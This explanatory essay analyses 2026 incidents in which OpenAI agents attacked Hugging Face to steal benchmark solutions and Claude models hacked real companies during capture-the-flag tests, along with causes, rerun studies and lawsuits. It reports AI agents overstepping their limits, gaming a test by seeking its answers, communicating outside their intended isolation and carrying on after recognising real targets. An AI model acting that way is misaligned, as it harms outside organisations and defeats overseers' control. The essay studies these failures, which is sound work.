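OpenAI gave the agents the goal of solving the challenges in ExploitGym. The agents themselves set an intermediate goal of getting the solutions or information about the scoring, and then chose Hugging Face as a place that might have either.

Suppose a company tells a courier to deliver a parcel by noon, and the courier steals a car to get there in time. The company set the goal, but the courier decided to steal a car and picked which one.

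Agents normally form intermediate aims. The GPT-4 agent in the 2024 website test formed one whenever it decided to try a particular kind of attack. Those aims stayed within the website it had been given and served the task as the researchers intended it. Stealing the solutions to a hacking test doesn't serve the task as intended, because a copied answer doesn't show that a model can exploit the flaw. The July agents kept the assigned goal only in the sense that they were still trying to pass the test.

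The agents' choice of target was fairly narrow. Researchers often publish datasets on Hugging Face, so it is an obvious place to look for a benchmark's solutions. The agents also got into four accounts on other services and used two of them to support the attack. The owners of those two became victims only because their accounts were useful.

Nor did each of the 700 agents choose Hugging Face independently. PBS reports that agents which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found ways to communicate and began picking up tasks from one another. An agent that joined late was following a plan that other agents had already made. Still, about 1,200 agents were communicating and only around 700 took part in the attack, which suggests that the assignment didn't make joining inevitable. (Some of the others may simply have finished before they heard about it.)

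### Independent action, excessive pursuit or operator failure

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) says that "No human directed the attack." This is right in the sense that no human chose the target. But the reasons the agents gave for joining had to do with the test, so it would be wrong to infer that they had some purpose of their own, such as harming Hugging Face.

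OpenAI says the agents pursued their assigned task too far. It describes the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution and willing to go to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) likewise says that agents in general may exceed their authorised scope without malicious intent. This explains why the agents broke into a company that might hold benchmark data rather than, say, a bank. The explanation is convenient for OpenAI because it makes the models sound overzealous rather than dangerous, but what is known of the agents' reasons supports it.

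There is also a good case that OpenAI, as the operator, was at fault. Axios reports that an OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission about a month before the alert of 27 June. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Its training may also have encouraged the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit parts of their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken, and were sometimes rewarded for it.

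The benchmark's own paper had already shown that models would leave the assigned route if they found an easier one, though this is far less serious than attacking another company. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that the paper came out in May 2026, with OpenAI researchers among its sixteen authors. In the benchmark paper's tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted because it got the other 90 through a vulnerability other than the assigned one.

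These explanations are mostly compatible because they address different questions: who picked the target, why the agents wanted it, and who could have prevented the attack. Similarly, a courier may steal a car only to make a delivery on time, and the courier's company may have ignored earlier thefts, even though nobody at the company picked the car.

These accounts conflict only in their stronger versions. If "independent" means that the agents had aims unrelated to the test, then excessive pursuit of the test is a competing and better explanation. "Operator failure" is false if it means that the agents only did as they were told. Poor containment explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but it doesn't explain why they went there.

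### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January 2026, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

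In all four cases, Claude was attempting a capture-the-flag challenge built by Irregular, the security company that also tests models on unreported flaws. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. None of the instructions specified which systems were part of the exercise.

| Agent | Goal set by people | System attacked | How it became the target |
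|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Solve ExploitGym's challenges | Hugging Face | The agents inferred that it might hold the solutions |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Get a flag from a fictional company | A real company with the same name | Irregular had picked the name, and Claude took the real company for the assigned one |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Get a flag in a fictional scenario | A security company, among 15 real systems that ran Claude's malicious software | Claude put the software in a public repository, and the company's scanner installed it |
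| Anthropic's internal research model | Get a flag from a fictional target | One company's web application | Claude scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the assigned one |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Get a flag in a fictional scenario | Outside organisations | Not explained in detail; the model had been unable to abort its task |

The Opus 4.7 case was largely one of mistaken identity, and Irregular's choice of name contributed to the mistake. According to Anthropic's first report, it also had the most serious effects, because Claude obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

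When Mythos 5 chose its method, it expected the fictional company to install the software and did not know that the security company existed. But after the security company's scanner ran the software, Mythos 5 used the credentials it had obtained to get further into that company's systems. By then it was targeting a particular organisation, even if it thought the company was part of the exercise.

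The research model's case is most similar to that of the agents at Hugging Face, since nobody had directed it to the company it attacked. But OpenAI's agents picked a target that might have something useful to them, whereas the research model seems to have ended up attacking this company because it was easy to break into.

### Whether Claude thought the targets were real

Whether a model mistakes a real target for a simulated one also matters. An actor who fires a real gun, thinking it is a prop, hasn't chosen to shoot anyone. Similarly, if Claude mistook real companies for parts of a simulation, it didn't fully choose to attack outsiders. OpenAI does not offer this excuse for its own agents, which went to Hugging Face because of what the real platform might contain.

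In July, Anthropic largely accepted the excuse, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning the test's set-up was more at fault than the models' values. But it acknowledged that Opus 4.7 had recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and that this had not made it stop.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It now found that the models showed biased reasoning, reading the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm.

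Much of the evidence came from editing what a model had seen up to some point in its original run, then restarting it from there. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was on the real internet, it became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the signs were unambiguous.

The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the run, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the attack. This is fairly strong evidence that trying to finish the task had distorted its judgement.

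The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clear instructions about scope might have prevented that incident. The research model had originally stopped by itself when it concluded that its target was real, which Anthropic counted as a hopeful sign in July. But it carried on in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

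In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to say what they would do on the real internet.

Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated, and it found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. So in its cases too, an operator made a mistake and the agents went too far in pursuing a goal that people had set. Its correction is also a reason for caution about the OpenAI case, because what is known of those agents' motives also comes largely from their own written reasoning.

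Accidental internet access can't explain every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which Britain's AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there.

Another OpenAI case may be more troubling, if the reports are right. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports an allegation that in May thousands of OpenAI's agents ignored instructions and took control of a German website. Ignoring instructions goes further than what happened in July, when agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

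### Who counts as the actor in law

Hacking laws generally assume that a person did the hacking. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company could be liable under the main American hacking law when the "actor" is an AI agent. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the conduct OpenAI described would probably be illegal under that law if a person had done it. The law is difficult to apply here because no individual operator directed the agents.

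Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it "autonomously caused the harm". A legal non-profit relied on this rule when it sued OpenAI in September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. California has since sued the company too, and OpenAI complained that the state appeared to be singling it out, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026).

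Under California's rule, a company can't defend itself by arguing that its AI system acted autonomously, even if that is true. The non-profit also alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused the access, which may be hard to prove if no employee knew about the attack while it was happening. A court could therefore find for either side without deciding how autonomous the agents were.

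The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but the EU's AI Act exempts research activities, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers such incidents. If it does, the companies would have to answer for their own risk assessments, so regulators may not have to decide who chose the targets.
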